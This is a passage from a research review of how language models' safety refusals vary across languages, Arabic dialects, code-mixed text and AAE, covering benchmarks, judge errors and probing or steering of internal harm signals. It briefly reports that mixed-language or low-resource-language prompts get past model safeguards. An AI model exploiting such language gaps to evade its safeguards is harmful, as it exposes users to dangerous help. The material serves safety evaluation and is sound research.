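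*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety, an early translated benchmark with 2,800 items in each of ten languages. The items cover 14 categories, such as crime, privacy and insults. Most came from a Chinese dataset. The researchers removed those that only made sense in China, ran the rest through Google Translate and paid professional translators to correct the results. The first round of corrections changed 15.5% of the translations and the second 3.4%.

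The unsafe response rate is the share of a model's answers that the judge labels unsafe. For the version of ChatGPT that Wang and colleagues tested, the rate was 1.0% in English, 8.1% in Chinese, 9.2% in Arabic, 18.3% in Hindi and 37.4% in Bengali.

Some of these unsafe answers may be misunderstandings. One XSafety category gives the model two ways to keep warm, using antifreeze or wrapping in a blanket, and asks for the unsafe one. If the model picks the blanket, the answer counts as unsafe, even if the model misread the question in Bengali and would never recommend antifreeze.

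The safety judgments also contain errors. For most categories, the researchers translated the answers into English and asked ChatGPT whether they were safe. People who checked 1,400 of these judgments found 88.5% correct. The 11.5% error rate is larger than the gap between English and Chinese, although it matters less for the larger gap between English and Bengali. GPT-4 was no better as a judge. Of 100 answers on which it disagreed with ChatGPT, 70 were safe answers that GPT-4 had wrongly labelled unsafe.

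### The same requests in five Arabic dialects

Arabic allows a closer test of standard language, because researchers can compare the standard variety with dialects of the same language. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,270 harmful requests, each in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and the Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan dialects. Nearly all came from nine existing datasets, including XSafety. Two AI models screened the requests, and people settled the disagreements and checked that each request was harmful and in the right category.

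Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash translated the approved requests from MSA into the dialects. It initially refused 157 of them, but the researchers recovered all but two by trying again or using another model. Without this step, the benchmark would have lost some of its most harmful requests, a problem that affects any safety benchmark made by machine translation.

The dialect versions may not resemble what people write. Arabic speakers had written some of the original requests in dialect, but those datasets didn't record which dialect each request was in, so the researchers converted everything to MSA first. A request written in Egyptian Arabic could therefore be converted to MSA and then machine-translated back into Egyptian Arabic. Native speakers audited 120 translations, all into Egyptian Arabic.

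Abdelnasser and colleagues measure the effect of dialect with a figure they call Dialect Shift:

Dialect Shift = unsafe response rate in the dialect − unsafe response rate in MSA

Both rates are averages over 11 harm categories, with each category counting equally. Karnak, an Arabic model, had a rate of 21.5% in MSA and 26.6% in Lebanese, so its Dialect Shift for Lebanese is +5.1 percentage points. The table lists the four models from the safest to the least safe in MSA:

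| Model | Unsafe response rate in MSA | Dialect Shift across the five dialects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 1.3% | +2.0 to +4.6 points |
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | −1.6 to +0.9 points |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | +1.1 to +2.2 points |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | +2.6 to +5.1 points |

A model's rate in MSA doesn't predict how much it changes in dialect. Qwen, a general multilingual model, was the safest in MSA, but its shifts were nearly as large as those of Karnak, the least safe. Qwen's shifts were much larger in proportion, with its rate rising to at least two and a half times its MSA level, while Karnak's rose by less than a quarter. ALLaM became slightly safer in Saudi and Egyptian, and its average change over the five dialects was too small to distinguish from zero. The models ranked in largely the same order in every variety. A developer can therefore use a test in MSA to help choose the safer model,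 but not to measure how much protection dialect speakers lose.

More than half of Qwen's shift comes from one category, intellectual property, which covers requests that would infringe copyrights, patents or trademarks. Qwen's unsafe rate for these rose from 3.0% in MSA to between 17.5% and 33.1% in the dialects. The published percentages imply that the category contains only about 166 requests, or 2% of the benchmark, but it has one eleventh of the weight in the average. When every request counts equally, Qwen's overall rate rises from 1.4% to between 2.5% and 3.6%.

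Karnak also gave unsafe answers to requests about weapons of mass destruction more often in the dialects (between 50.2% and 59.3%) than in MSA (42.9%). On the same requests, ALLaM's rate of unsafe answers was lower in the dialects, averaging 11.4% compared with 19.5% in MSA.

The choice of safety classifier affects these results as much as the dialect does. The researchers compared three classifiers with people's labels for 1,440 answers. Qwen3Guard matched these labels 84.7% of the time, Llama Guard 4 65.3% and PolyGuard 59.0%. PolyGuard found 6.7% of the unsafe answers. For Karnak's answers across all six varieties, Qwen3Guard gives an unsafe rate of 19.8% if "controversial" answers count as unsafe and 9.1% if they don't, while PolyGuard gives 0.8%. Even the direction of a shift can depend on the classifier. In Moroccan, Qwen's unsafe rate was ten times its MSA rate according to Llama Guard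 4, but half its MSA rate according to PolyGuard. The Dialect Shift figures use Qwen3Guard and count "controversial" answers as unsafe. This is the most defensible choice, but it means that the figures include borderline answers.

The people who labelled those 1,440 answers also recorded which language variety each was in. Although five sixths of the requests were in a dialect, 98.5% of the answers were in MSA. The reward models that Mire and colleagues tested would have encouraged the same pattern in English, since they scored standard English replies higher even after a prompt in African American English (AAE). Because nearly all the answers the judge read were in MSA, whatever the dialect of the request, a poor grasp of dialect by the judge is less likely to explain the shifts in the safety comparison.

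### Requests that dialect speakers wrote

The 24,051 prompts in *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) are more natural. Regional teams wrote harmful and harmless prompts in MSA and in Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan Arabic. The annotators labelled the prompts and checked one another's work. Before they discussed their disagreements, they agreed closely on whether a prompt was safe, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

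The researchers sent 500 of these prompts to seven models, and GPT-5.2 judged the answers:

| Model | Unsafe answers out of 500 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 23 | 4.60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 2.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 2.00% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8 | 1.60% |
| Fanar v2 | 5 | 1.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.60% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 1 | 0.20% |

These rates are probably too low. A person who relabelled 242 of the answers agreed with GPT-5.2 on 77.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.44, and GPT-5.2 tended to miss unsafe answers. The error rate in this sample can't be used to estimate how many of all the answers were unsafe, though, because the sample must have contained far more flagged answers than a random one would. GPT-5.2 flagged only 60 of the 3,500 answers, so a random 242 would include about four flagged ones, and with 77.7% agreement kappa could then hardly exceed 0.1.

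The study also doesn't report separate rates for each dialect. Nearly half of the full dataset is in MSA, and the 500 prompts followed its mix of varieties. A model could have refused every MSA prompt and given harmful answers to dialect prompts at about twice the overall rate, without the difference showing in the total. The results suggest that harmful answers to Arabic prompts are uncommon in these models, but they can't confirm or contradict the shifts in *SalamahBench*.

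Fanar 2, which appears to be the one model common to both benchmarks, had an unsafe rate of 9.2% in *SalamahBench* and 1.0% here. The benchmarks differ in their requests, their judge and their treatment of borderline answers, so a rate from one safety benchmark is a poor guide to the rate in another. Comparisons are more reliable within a benchmark, where every language has the same requests and the same judge.

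Zaghouani and colleagues also trained classifiers to label prompts as safe or unsafe, as a safety filter does. The best one started from a model pre-trained on Arabic tweets. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops when a classifier misses harmful prompts or flags safe ones, was at least 0.95 in every variety except Moroccan, where it was 0.85. A shortage of Moroccan training examples probably doesn't explain the gap, because the dataset has more than twice as many prompts in Moroccan as in Algerian. The researchers suspect that the pre-training text contained too little Moroccan Arabic. If so, adding Moroccan examples to a filter's training data may not be enough to make it work as well in Moroccan as in the other varieties.

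### Answers that neither refuse nor comply

Deflections are common in some low-resource languages, and a benchmark with only two labels has to count them as either safe or harmful. That choice determines whether a model that can't read a language looks well protected or dangerous in it.

Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, shows how much this choice matters. Dahir, a native speaker, translated 100 harmful requests from two English benchmarks into Somali and put both versions to four small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled nearly all the answers as refusals, compliance or "unclear", a label for text that was incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language. None of the English answers was unclear. Each number below is out of 100:

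| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in English | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

The refusal gap between English and Somali ranges from 40 points for Gemma to 93 for Llama. A two-label benchmark that counted every response other than a refusal as harmful would give Llama an unsafe rate of 93% in Somali, even though Llama complied with only 12 requests. Aya complied with fewer requests in Somali than in English.

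Even the "complied" label overstates the danger. Dahir reread the 30 Somali answers with this label and found that only nine were coherent passages written mainly in Somali. All nine came from Gemma, which had the smallest refusal gap of the four models and would look the least worrying in Somali by that measure alone. A model needs some command of a language to refuse in it, but the same ability lets it write a usable harmful answer.

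To check how well the models handle Somali in general, Dahir gave them 50 harmless requests. Gemma gave helpful answers to 32% of them, and the other three models to at most 2%. Aya refused 34% of the harmless requests but only 5% of the harmful ones, so its refusals in Somali were evidently not based on an understanding of which requests were dangerous.

The study is small, and the models are well behind current ones. Dahir alone translated the requests, checked the judge and labelled the harmless control. Three of the four models ran in a compressed form, which may harm their performance in Somali more than in English. The English requests come from well-known benchmarks that may have been in the models' training data, which may explain some of the perfect English refusal rates. None of this is likely to explain gaps of 70 points or more, but it makes the exact figures uncertain.

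*TukaBench* applies the same three-way distinction to newer and larger models. Its harmful requests are in English and seven African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Yorùbá and Amharic. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the requests, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The African figures below are averages over six of the languages:

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Deflected, English | Deflected, African languages |
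|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 80.7% | 79.9% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 90.7% | 83.1% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 76.0% | 53.6% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.1% | 15.6% | 64.8% | 75.5% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Average of 16 models | 15.8% | 17.2% | 78.1% | 62.7% | 6.1% | 20.1% |

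On average, refusals fell by 15.4 points in the African languages, while deflections rose by 14 points and harmful answers by only 1.4. The models differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more than twice as many harmful answers in the African languages as in English, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave fewer. Gemma 3 refused more often in the African languages than in English.

Human labels show a higher rate of harmful answers than GPT-4.1's labels do. For each of six languages, three native speakers labelled five models' answers to 50 of the requests. GPT-4.1's labels matched their majority verdict 65% of the time overall, 80% in Swahili and 57% in Amharic. The speakers labelled 33% of the answers harmful, 32% deflections and 35% refusals. For the same five models on the full set of requests, GPT-4.1's labels average about 18% harmful, 16% deflected and 66% refused. The 50 requests may have been harder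 than the rest, but all five models had a higher harmful rate in the human labels. GPT-4.1 may therefore have missed many harmful answers in the African languages, and the true gap with English could be well above 1.4 points. The study has no human labels for English answers, so the size of the true gap is still unknown.

The content of the requests matters as well as their language. Native speakers adapted 100 requests from a US benchmark to African settings, for instance by naming Ugandan school exams. In the African languages, GPT-5.2's average harmful rate rose from about 3% on the directly translated requests to 11% on the adapted ones. This supports the researchers' argument that translated benchmarks underestimate the risk. But the rate also rose in English, from 1% to 7% for GPT-5.2 and from 3% to 23% for GPT-4o. Much of the effect therefore comes from the content of the adapted requests,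 which are more detailed than the originals.

Better comprehension can increase harm for a time. On Amharic requests set in African contexts, Grok 4.3 deflected far less often than Grok 3, but its rate of harmful responses was higher, at 18.4% compared with 13.1%. Grok 4.3 apparently answered some requests the older model had failed to understand.

### Mixed language

Many people mix languages every day, so a safety benchmark should include text like theirs. Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, a survey of the field, that bilingual speakers tend to switch where the grammars of both languages fit together, and not between a word's root and its ending. Much of the mixed text that researchers use is synthetic, and automatic methods can break these rules or produce mixtures that nobody would write. Speakers also often write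 Hindi and other languages in Latin letters without fixed spelling. A model that fails on synthetic text may be reacting to its strangeness, so the failure is weak evidence of how the model treats ordinary bilingual users.

Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which mixed-language prompts bypassed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 67% of the time and those of GPT-4 40% of the time. Both models are obsolete, and the result doesn't hold for the everyday kind of mixing in *TukaBench*. For that test, a model mixed English with African languages in 343 requests, following examples by fluent bilingual speakers, and native speakers corrected its output.

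The benchmark includes the same requests in English and in the African languages alone, which makes a three-way comparison possible. These are the average rates of harmful answers:

| Model | English | African languages | Mixed with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 26.0% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.3% | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 16.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7% | 29.7% | 21.8% |
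| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.8% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 22.2% | 19.8% | 18.9% |

No model gave harmful answers to mixed requests noticeably more often than to English ones, and all six gave them less often than to requests in an African language alone. Deflections also became rarer. In Claude Haiku 4.5 they fell by about half, from 29% to 14%, presumably because the English words helped the model interpret the request. GPT-4.1 judged these answers too, so the weaknesses already described apply, but the comparison does not support the idea that ordinary language mixing is especially dangerous.

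There is less evidence on Hindi-English "Hinglish", and it mostly concerns other abilities. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tests models on instructions that mix English with Hindi, Tamil, Bengali or Gujarati in Latin letters. In its toxicity task, most models scored below 50% at detecting harm, which is a serious weakness for a model used as a filter or a judge. The score doesn't show how often the same model would answer a harmful request, because a chatbot can refuse a request without being able to classify someone else's text. In the same benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models nearly always replied in English.

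*Safety Alignment Illusion* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured stereotypes about Indian groups in English, Hinglish and four other Indian languages. GPT-4o produced the translations, and bilingual annotators corrected them and rated how well they preserved each stereotype, which is different from how natural they sound. The study then compared the probabilities that six open models assigned to a stereotyped ending to a sentence and to its opposite. The average bias was lowest in Hinglish, at 1.30, compared with 1.40 in English and 1.46 in Bengali. Yet the paper's statistical tests found significantly less bias in English than in Hinglish or any other language. Because the averages and the tests disagree, the study can't establish whether Hinglish speakers encounter more stereotypes. It is also weak evidence about safety training, because one of the six models was GPT-2, which predates modern alignment.

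For Singapore, researchers have mainly tested filters. *Lost in Localization* (2025) describes RabakBench, a set of about 5,300 items adapted to Singapore that people helped validate. The researchers ran commercial moderation services on its Singlish texts. Amazon's had an F1 score of 71 out of 100 for hateful content, but only 30 for insults and 27 for self-harm. A low F1 score doesn't show whether a filter mainly missed harms or raised false alarms. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for seven South-East Asian languages, points out that RabakBench's texts come from online forums. They are therefore more natural than machine-made mixtures, but they are messages between people, not requests to a chatbot.

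Local data seems to help filters. Lemofouet and colleagues describe LionGuard 2, a small classifier that was trained on data including Singlish and uses harm categories specific to Singapore. It beat commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks, and its developers found that adding directly translated training data made it worse.

For *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of image generators, participants in the Global South wrote prompts, many of which mixed languages. The researchers translated the non-English parts into English and ran both versions through ShieldGemma, a safety filter. For 2.13% of the prompts, the filter flagged the English version but passed the mixed-language original. It rated more than 90% of the prompts safe in either version, so 2.13% is a noticeable share of those it could have caught. An image generator or chatbot might still refuse a prompt that the filter passed.

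### What a missing refusal says about values

Most of the requests in these benchmarks concern things such as fraud, malware, weapons and violence. There is no reason to think that Somali speakers want a chatbot to help with these any more than English speakers do. A weak refusal in Somali or Moroccan Arabic therefore does not show that the model's developers left out the values of those speakers. When a model refuses such a request only in English, speakers of other languages probably agree with the rule but get less protection from it.

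One cause may be a lack of safety training in the language. Abdelnasser and colleagues note that the developers of Fanar and ALLaM describe their work on Arabic language and culture but don't describe any safety training aimed at specifically Arabic risks. Lim and colleagues' safety tuning in Singlish suggests that such training can help, but it may not be enough for languages that a model barely knows. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which alignment improved safety mainly in languages well represented in pre-training.

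Poor comprehension is the other main cause, and it explains much of the result in Somali and some of the results in *TukaBench*. Developers can't fix it by recruiting annotators with different values. But poor comprehension can't explain everything, because models generally understand Arabic far better than Somali, yet Karnak and Qwen still gave more unsafe answers in every dialect than in MSA.

One old experiment suggests that a model may learn the right rule but fail to apply it in another language. Wang and colleagues told ChatGPT to think in English before answering in the user's language. This reduced the rate of unsafe answers in other languages by 42%, and in Russian from 13.0% to 2.7%. The instruction added no new values or safety data. But it may have worked by improving comprehension or by making the model generally more cautious, so measurements inside models are a better way to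 tell whether a model recognises harm in a language where it doesn't refuse.

A real difference in values is most likely where people disagree about what counts as harm, as they do about copyright and political speech. Copyright requests account for most of Qwen's Dialect Shift in *SalamahBench*, but Dahir left them out of the Somali benchmark on the grounds that they concern intellectual property, not safety. Abdelnasser and colleagues moved requests first labelled "Politically Sensitive Topics" into the defamation category. Some Arabic speakers would regard an answer to such a request as legitimate criticism, and for them a higher "unsafe" rate could be an improvement.

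English-language research still supplies many of the definitions of harm. *SalamahBench* uses the categories of ML Commons, an industry consortium, and both the Somali and the African benchmarks start from English collections of harmful requests. A 2025 review of nearly 300 publications, cited by Lemofouet and colleagues, found a growing gap between safety research on English and on other languages. In their own review, Lemofouet and colleagues add that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than the languages of other multilingual regions, and that translation remains the main way to create them.

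The review by Lemofouet and colleagues repeats the mistaken claim that the Singlish experiment reduced toxicity by 99%. They used Claude Sonnet to screen papers for relevance and included only studies written in English, so they may have missed work published in the languages concerned.

To find out whether a model's refusals match the values of dialect speakers, researchers would have to ask those speakers which requests it should decline. *ArabicDialectSafety* comes closest to doing this, because annotators from the region decided which prompts were unsafe. But they followed a manual that defined harm, and they agreed least about harassment, with a kappa of 0.72. Bullying and harassment also depend heavily on what a community regards as an insult or a joke, so requests involving them are more likely to reveal unrepresented values than requests about weapons.

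## What measurements inside models show about the cause

When a model gives a harmful answer in Swahili, it may have misunderstood the request, or it may have detected the harm but failed to refuse. The answer alone often doesn't show which happened, so researchers examine the calculations inside the model. They can also study base models, which have been pre-trained but not aligned, to check whether a difference between language varieties existed before any annotator compared answers.

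The evidence suggests that these problems have different causes. In low-resource languages, models often detect blatant harm but don't refuse, and they are poor at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in less obvious cases. With African American English (AAE), at least part of the difference exists before alignment.

### Hidden states, probes and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers. The models in these studies have roughly 30 to 40. For every token, each layer produces a hidden state, which is a list of several thousand numbers that the next layer takes as input. The hidden state at the last token of a request reflects the whole request and helps determine how the answer begins.

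A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to give a score. To build a probe for harmfulness, researchers train it on the hidden states of requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, then test it on new requests. They usually report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

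*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several ways a probe can mislead. A probe may rely on something that is only correlated with harmfulness, such as the length of the request, or find information that the model never uses.

Steering can test whether a signal inside a model affects its behaviour. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used it to make models continue AAE in AAE more often. In a simple example from *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025), subtracting the hidden state for "hate" from the one for "love" and adding the result to the model's hidden states as it writes should make the text more likely to mention love. Schut and colleagues found that signals taken from English text generally steered French, German, Dutch and Mandarin output better than signals taken from those languages, so a signal learned in one language can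 work in another.

A model could detect that a request is harmful without refusing it. Suppose a model refuses any request whose harmfulness score is above 5. In English, harmful requests score 7 to 9 and harmless ones 0 to 2. In Swahili, harmful requests score 3 to 4 and harmless ones −1 to 1. The AUC is 1 in both languages, but the model refuses every harmful request in English and none in Swahili. If the model could not read Swahili at all, harmful and harmless Swahili requests would get similar scores, and the AUC for Swahili would be close to 0.5.

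### Harm that models detect but do not refuse

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) found a similar pattern in three open models and 23 languages. It grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Ten, including English, Polish and Japanese, each had more than 1%, and seven, including Arabic and Hindi, each had between 0.1% and 1%. The six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each had less than 0.1%. Google Translate produced all the non-English requests.

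On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the low-resource languages. They refused only about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages.

To measure harmfulness inside the models, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, using only requests in the ten high-resource languages. When they removed this signal, Qwen refused almost no harmful requests in those languages, and Gemma and Llama refused fewer than 15%, so the signal influences refusals. It also separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages, usually with an AUC above 0.85. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource languages, as in the invented example.

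Aziz and colleagues then strengthened the signal. For each low-resource language, they adjusted a classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. If it labelled a request harmful, they added the signal while the model answered, and otherwise they removed it. The table shows how this changed refusals in the six low-resource languages:

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before | Harmful requests refused, after | Harmless requests refused, before | Harmless requests refused, after |
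|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% | 62.7% | 13.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3% | 90.8% | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% | 48.0% | 5.9% | 6.5% |

Steering restored many of the missing refusals without retraining, though all three models still refused less often than they did in high-resource languages. When the researchers used no examples from the low-resource languages, steering still helped Qwen and Gemma, but Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell to about 24%.

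These results fit the idea that safety training did not reach the low-resource languages. If nearly all the training examples were in English and a few other languages, a model would learn to refuse at the signal strength typical of those languages, but not at the weaker signal in Sinhala. This would also explain why a few dozen examples help, since the model already separates the two kinds of request and mainly needs a lower threshold for refusing.

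However, Aziz and colleagues did not train models with and without safety data in these languages, so they cannot show that the lack of safety data caused the gap. They grouped the languages by their share of web text, which is a better guide to pre-training data than to safety data. A shortage of pre-training text could also weaken the signal, because a model that only partly understands a request may not fully detect its harm.

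A weak signal doesn't explain all the failures either. The classifier had correctly labelled 67.8% of the harmful requests that Qwen still answered after steering, so Qwen answered those despite the added signal. In Gemma, the figure was only 6.3%, and the classifier had missed the rest. Without steering, Qwen's refusals in some languages also had little to do with whether a request was harmful. It refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones in Amharic, and 43.5% and 39.8% in Yoruba.

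The study also does not separate harmful answers from deflections, because GPT-4o mini labelled each answer only as a refusal or not. GPT-4o mini overcounted refusals too. When people checked 600 answers in the low-resource languages, they disagreed with 32 of its 146 refusal labels.

The study comes closest to testing dialect with IndoSafety, a benchmark in formal Indonesian, colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Native speakers wrote or edited its requests. Qwen refused 6.0% of the harmful ones, Gemma 14.9% and Llama 16.2%. With steering, these figures rose to 68.1%, 88.7% and 60.4%, and the classifier missed about 5% of the harmful requests. Most of the failures before steering therefore happened even though the signal was present. But these averages combine all five varieties, so they don't show whether the models protect people who write colloquial Indonesian less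 well than people who write formal Indonesian.

### Requests that only sound dangerous

The harmless requests that Aziz and colleagues used were everyday instructions from a separate dataset. A probe could tell them from requests for malware by their topic or wording, without any deeper grasp of harm. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, therefore tried a harder test. They used XSTest, whose harmless requests resemble its harmful ones. They trained probes on English requests and tested them on translations into nine languages. These are some of the AUCs for Qwen2.5 7B:

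| Language | Clearly different requests | Similar-sounding requests |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

With clearly different requests, the probe worked almost perfectly even in Amharic. With similar-sounding ones, it was barely better than chance in Amharic and much worse in Telugu and Swahili than in the other languages. Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, showed the same pattern. (The paper at one point calls XSTest's 200 harmful requests "safe", apparently by mistake.)

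Poor translation may explain some of the drop. A small translation model produced the test requests, and a literal translation could turn a question about how to "kill" a Python process into one about killing a snake. The researchers checked quality by translating the requests back into English, but this can undo a literal mistake and so hide it. Translation quality is unlikely to explain the whole drop, though. Telugu and Vietnamese did about equally well on this check, yet the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese.

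Tokenisation is another possible cause. Qwen's tokeniser splits Telugu into about eight tokens for every word of the English original, which might weaken the signal at the last token. Once Balani and Panda accounted for translation quality and tokenisation, the link between a language's resources and the drop was no longer statistically significant. With only nine languages, they could not separate the two explanations.

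Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harmfulness itself gets worse in low-resource languages. This weakens the broad claim in the title of the earlier study, but it does not explain why models answer blatantly harmful requests. Refusing to help with malware requires only the crude distinction that the probe found in every language, yet Qwen refused 22.9% of the harmful Swahili requests used by Aziz and colleagues. The new result matters more for the proposed repair, because strengthening a crude signal could make a model refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. The earlier study did not include such questions in its tests of steering.

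Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found signs of both poor comprehension and a failure to act. Native speakers checked harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and adapted them to local settings. The researchers then measured how far these requests moved a model's hidden states in the direction that harmful English requests do. The movement was less than 10% of the English amount in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was about 27%.

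Harmful and harmless requests can still be separated when the percentage is low, because a small shift is enough if the scores within each group vary little. But some percentages, including the one for Swahili in Qwen2.5, were slightly negative, which means that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones. This conflicts with the clear separation that Aziz and colleagues found in the same model family. The two studies used different requests and defined the harmful direction differently, so such measurements evidently depend a good deal on the method.

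Native speakers also read the models' answers. Mistral complied fluently with one harmful Swahili request, which suggests that it understood the request but failed to refuse. Many other answers were repetitive, garbled or in the wrong language. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational because they did not test the effect of changing the hidden states.

Models also differ in how closely safety is tied to particular languages. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) broke hidden states into simpler components and looked for those that predicted harmful or safe answers and those that predicted the language of the request. The two sets of components overlapped considerably in the later layers of Llama and Qwen but stayed largely separate in Gemma. Aziz and colleagues tested the same three models and found that Gemma kept most of its refusals in low-resource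 languages. The separation may have helped, but three models are too few to tell, and Upadhyaya and Sikdar tested none of the six low-resource languages.

Xinpeng Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model represents refusal in much the same way across languages in which it already refuses reliably. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) found that this largely held for Belarusian but much less for Bashkir and Tajik, in which the model rarely refused.

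### A truthfulness signal in Hinglish

Researchers have also looked for internal signals that a model's answer is wrong. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, tested whether a probe trained on Hindi or English could detect wrong answers in Hinglish. Three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gave a total of 17,022 answers to questions about short passages. Singh counted an answer as correct if its words overlapped enough with a reference answer.

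The probes worked well on Hinglish, with AUCs of 0.939 to 0.991 after training on Hindi and 0.876 to 0.939 after training on English. The models themselves did much worse in Hindi and Hinglish than in English:

| Model | Correct in English | Correct in Hindi | Correct in Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.5% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.9% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

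This appears to resemble the result for harmfulness, where the hidden states contain a useful signal even when the model behaves poorly, but the test makes the transfer from Hindi to Hinglish unusually easy. Singh created the Hinglish by replacing some content words in the Hindi questions and passages with English ones from a dictionary, and kept the Hindi grammar. The Hindi-trained probe was therefore trained on the same questions in Hindi, and may partly have learned which questions a model gets right instead of a general signal of truthfulness. The test also leaves out Hindi words written in Latin letters.

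The marking may partly explain the very low scores in Hindi. A correct answer in English to a Hindi question would share few words with the Hindi reference answer and be marked wrong, so the probe might detect the language of the answer. Also, only 17 of Mistral's 2,242 Hindi answers were marked correct, so its probe had very few correct answers to learn from. The study is encouraging for error detectors, but it needs repeating on Hinglish written by people.

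Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*. In low-resource languages, the models' accuracy on the tasks often fell several times as much as the error detectors' accuracy. However, the detectors did not transfer well to a new language without training examples in that language. The good transfer from Hindi to Singh's Hinglish may therefore depend on how much Hindi the mixture retained.

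### Differences that exist before alignment

The studies of refusals examined finished chatbots. In the parts of *The Dialect Tax* that do not concern reward models, Elle also measured base models, using paired texts in standard English and AAE. Elle wanted to find out whether a gap comes from how a model splits up words, from pre-training or from later stages.

Elle first checked that the paired texts had similar meanings, using a separate model that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. A score of 1 means that the model does not distinguish between the two texts. AAE tweets and their standard English versions scored 0.92 on average, rule-based translations scored above 0.98, and unrelated texts scored 0.41. This suggests that the paired texts mean nearly the same thing, but it doesn't show that the chatbots in the study understood them equally well. The score also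 depends on spelling. Tweets in which Elle had randomly replaced about 5% of the characters scored 0.956, higher than the AAE versions.

The tokeniser is an obvious possible cause of the accuracy gap between standard English and AAE, because it often has a single token for a standard word but splits the dialect spelling. For example, "building" may be one token and "buildin'" three. Elle removed this difference by giving nine aligned models every text one character at a time. The gap grew in five models and shrank in four, with no significant change overall, so the way a tokeniser splits words at the moment of use does not explain it. Tokenisation could still have affected what the models learned in pre-training, which used the usual tokens.

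Probes could also classify a question as AAE or standard English from the hidden states, with at least 99% accuracy for ordinary tokens and at least 86% for single characters. A model that served speakers of both dialects equally well could also encode dialect, for example to reply in the user's dialect, so this result is not evidence of worse treatment.

The clearest evidence of a difference before alignment comes from nine base models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Elle measured how well they predicted each token of the reasoning questions from the reward-model experiment. All nine predicted AAE less well than standard English, by an average of 0.56 nats (natural-log units) per token. The typical token was therefore about 1.75 times as probable in standard English (e^0.56 ≈ 1.75).

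Preference annotators cannot have caused this gap directly, because developers had not yet trained these models on anyone's comparisons. They could have influenced it indirectly if the pre-training data included text from earlier chatbots that annotators had helped to shape. The simpler explanation is that AAE is rarer than standard English in the models' training text. Rare forms are harder to predict, and a model can assign a sentence a low probability and still interpret it correctly, so the gap alone does not measure comprehension or prejudice.

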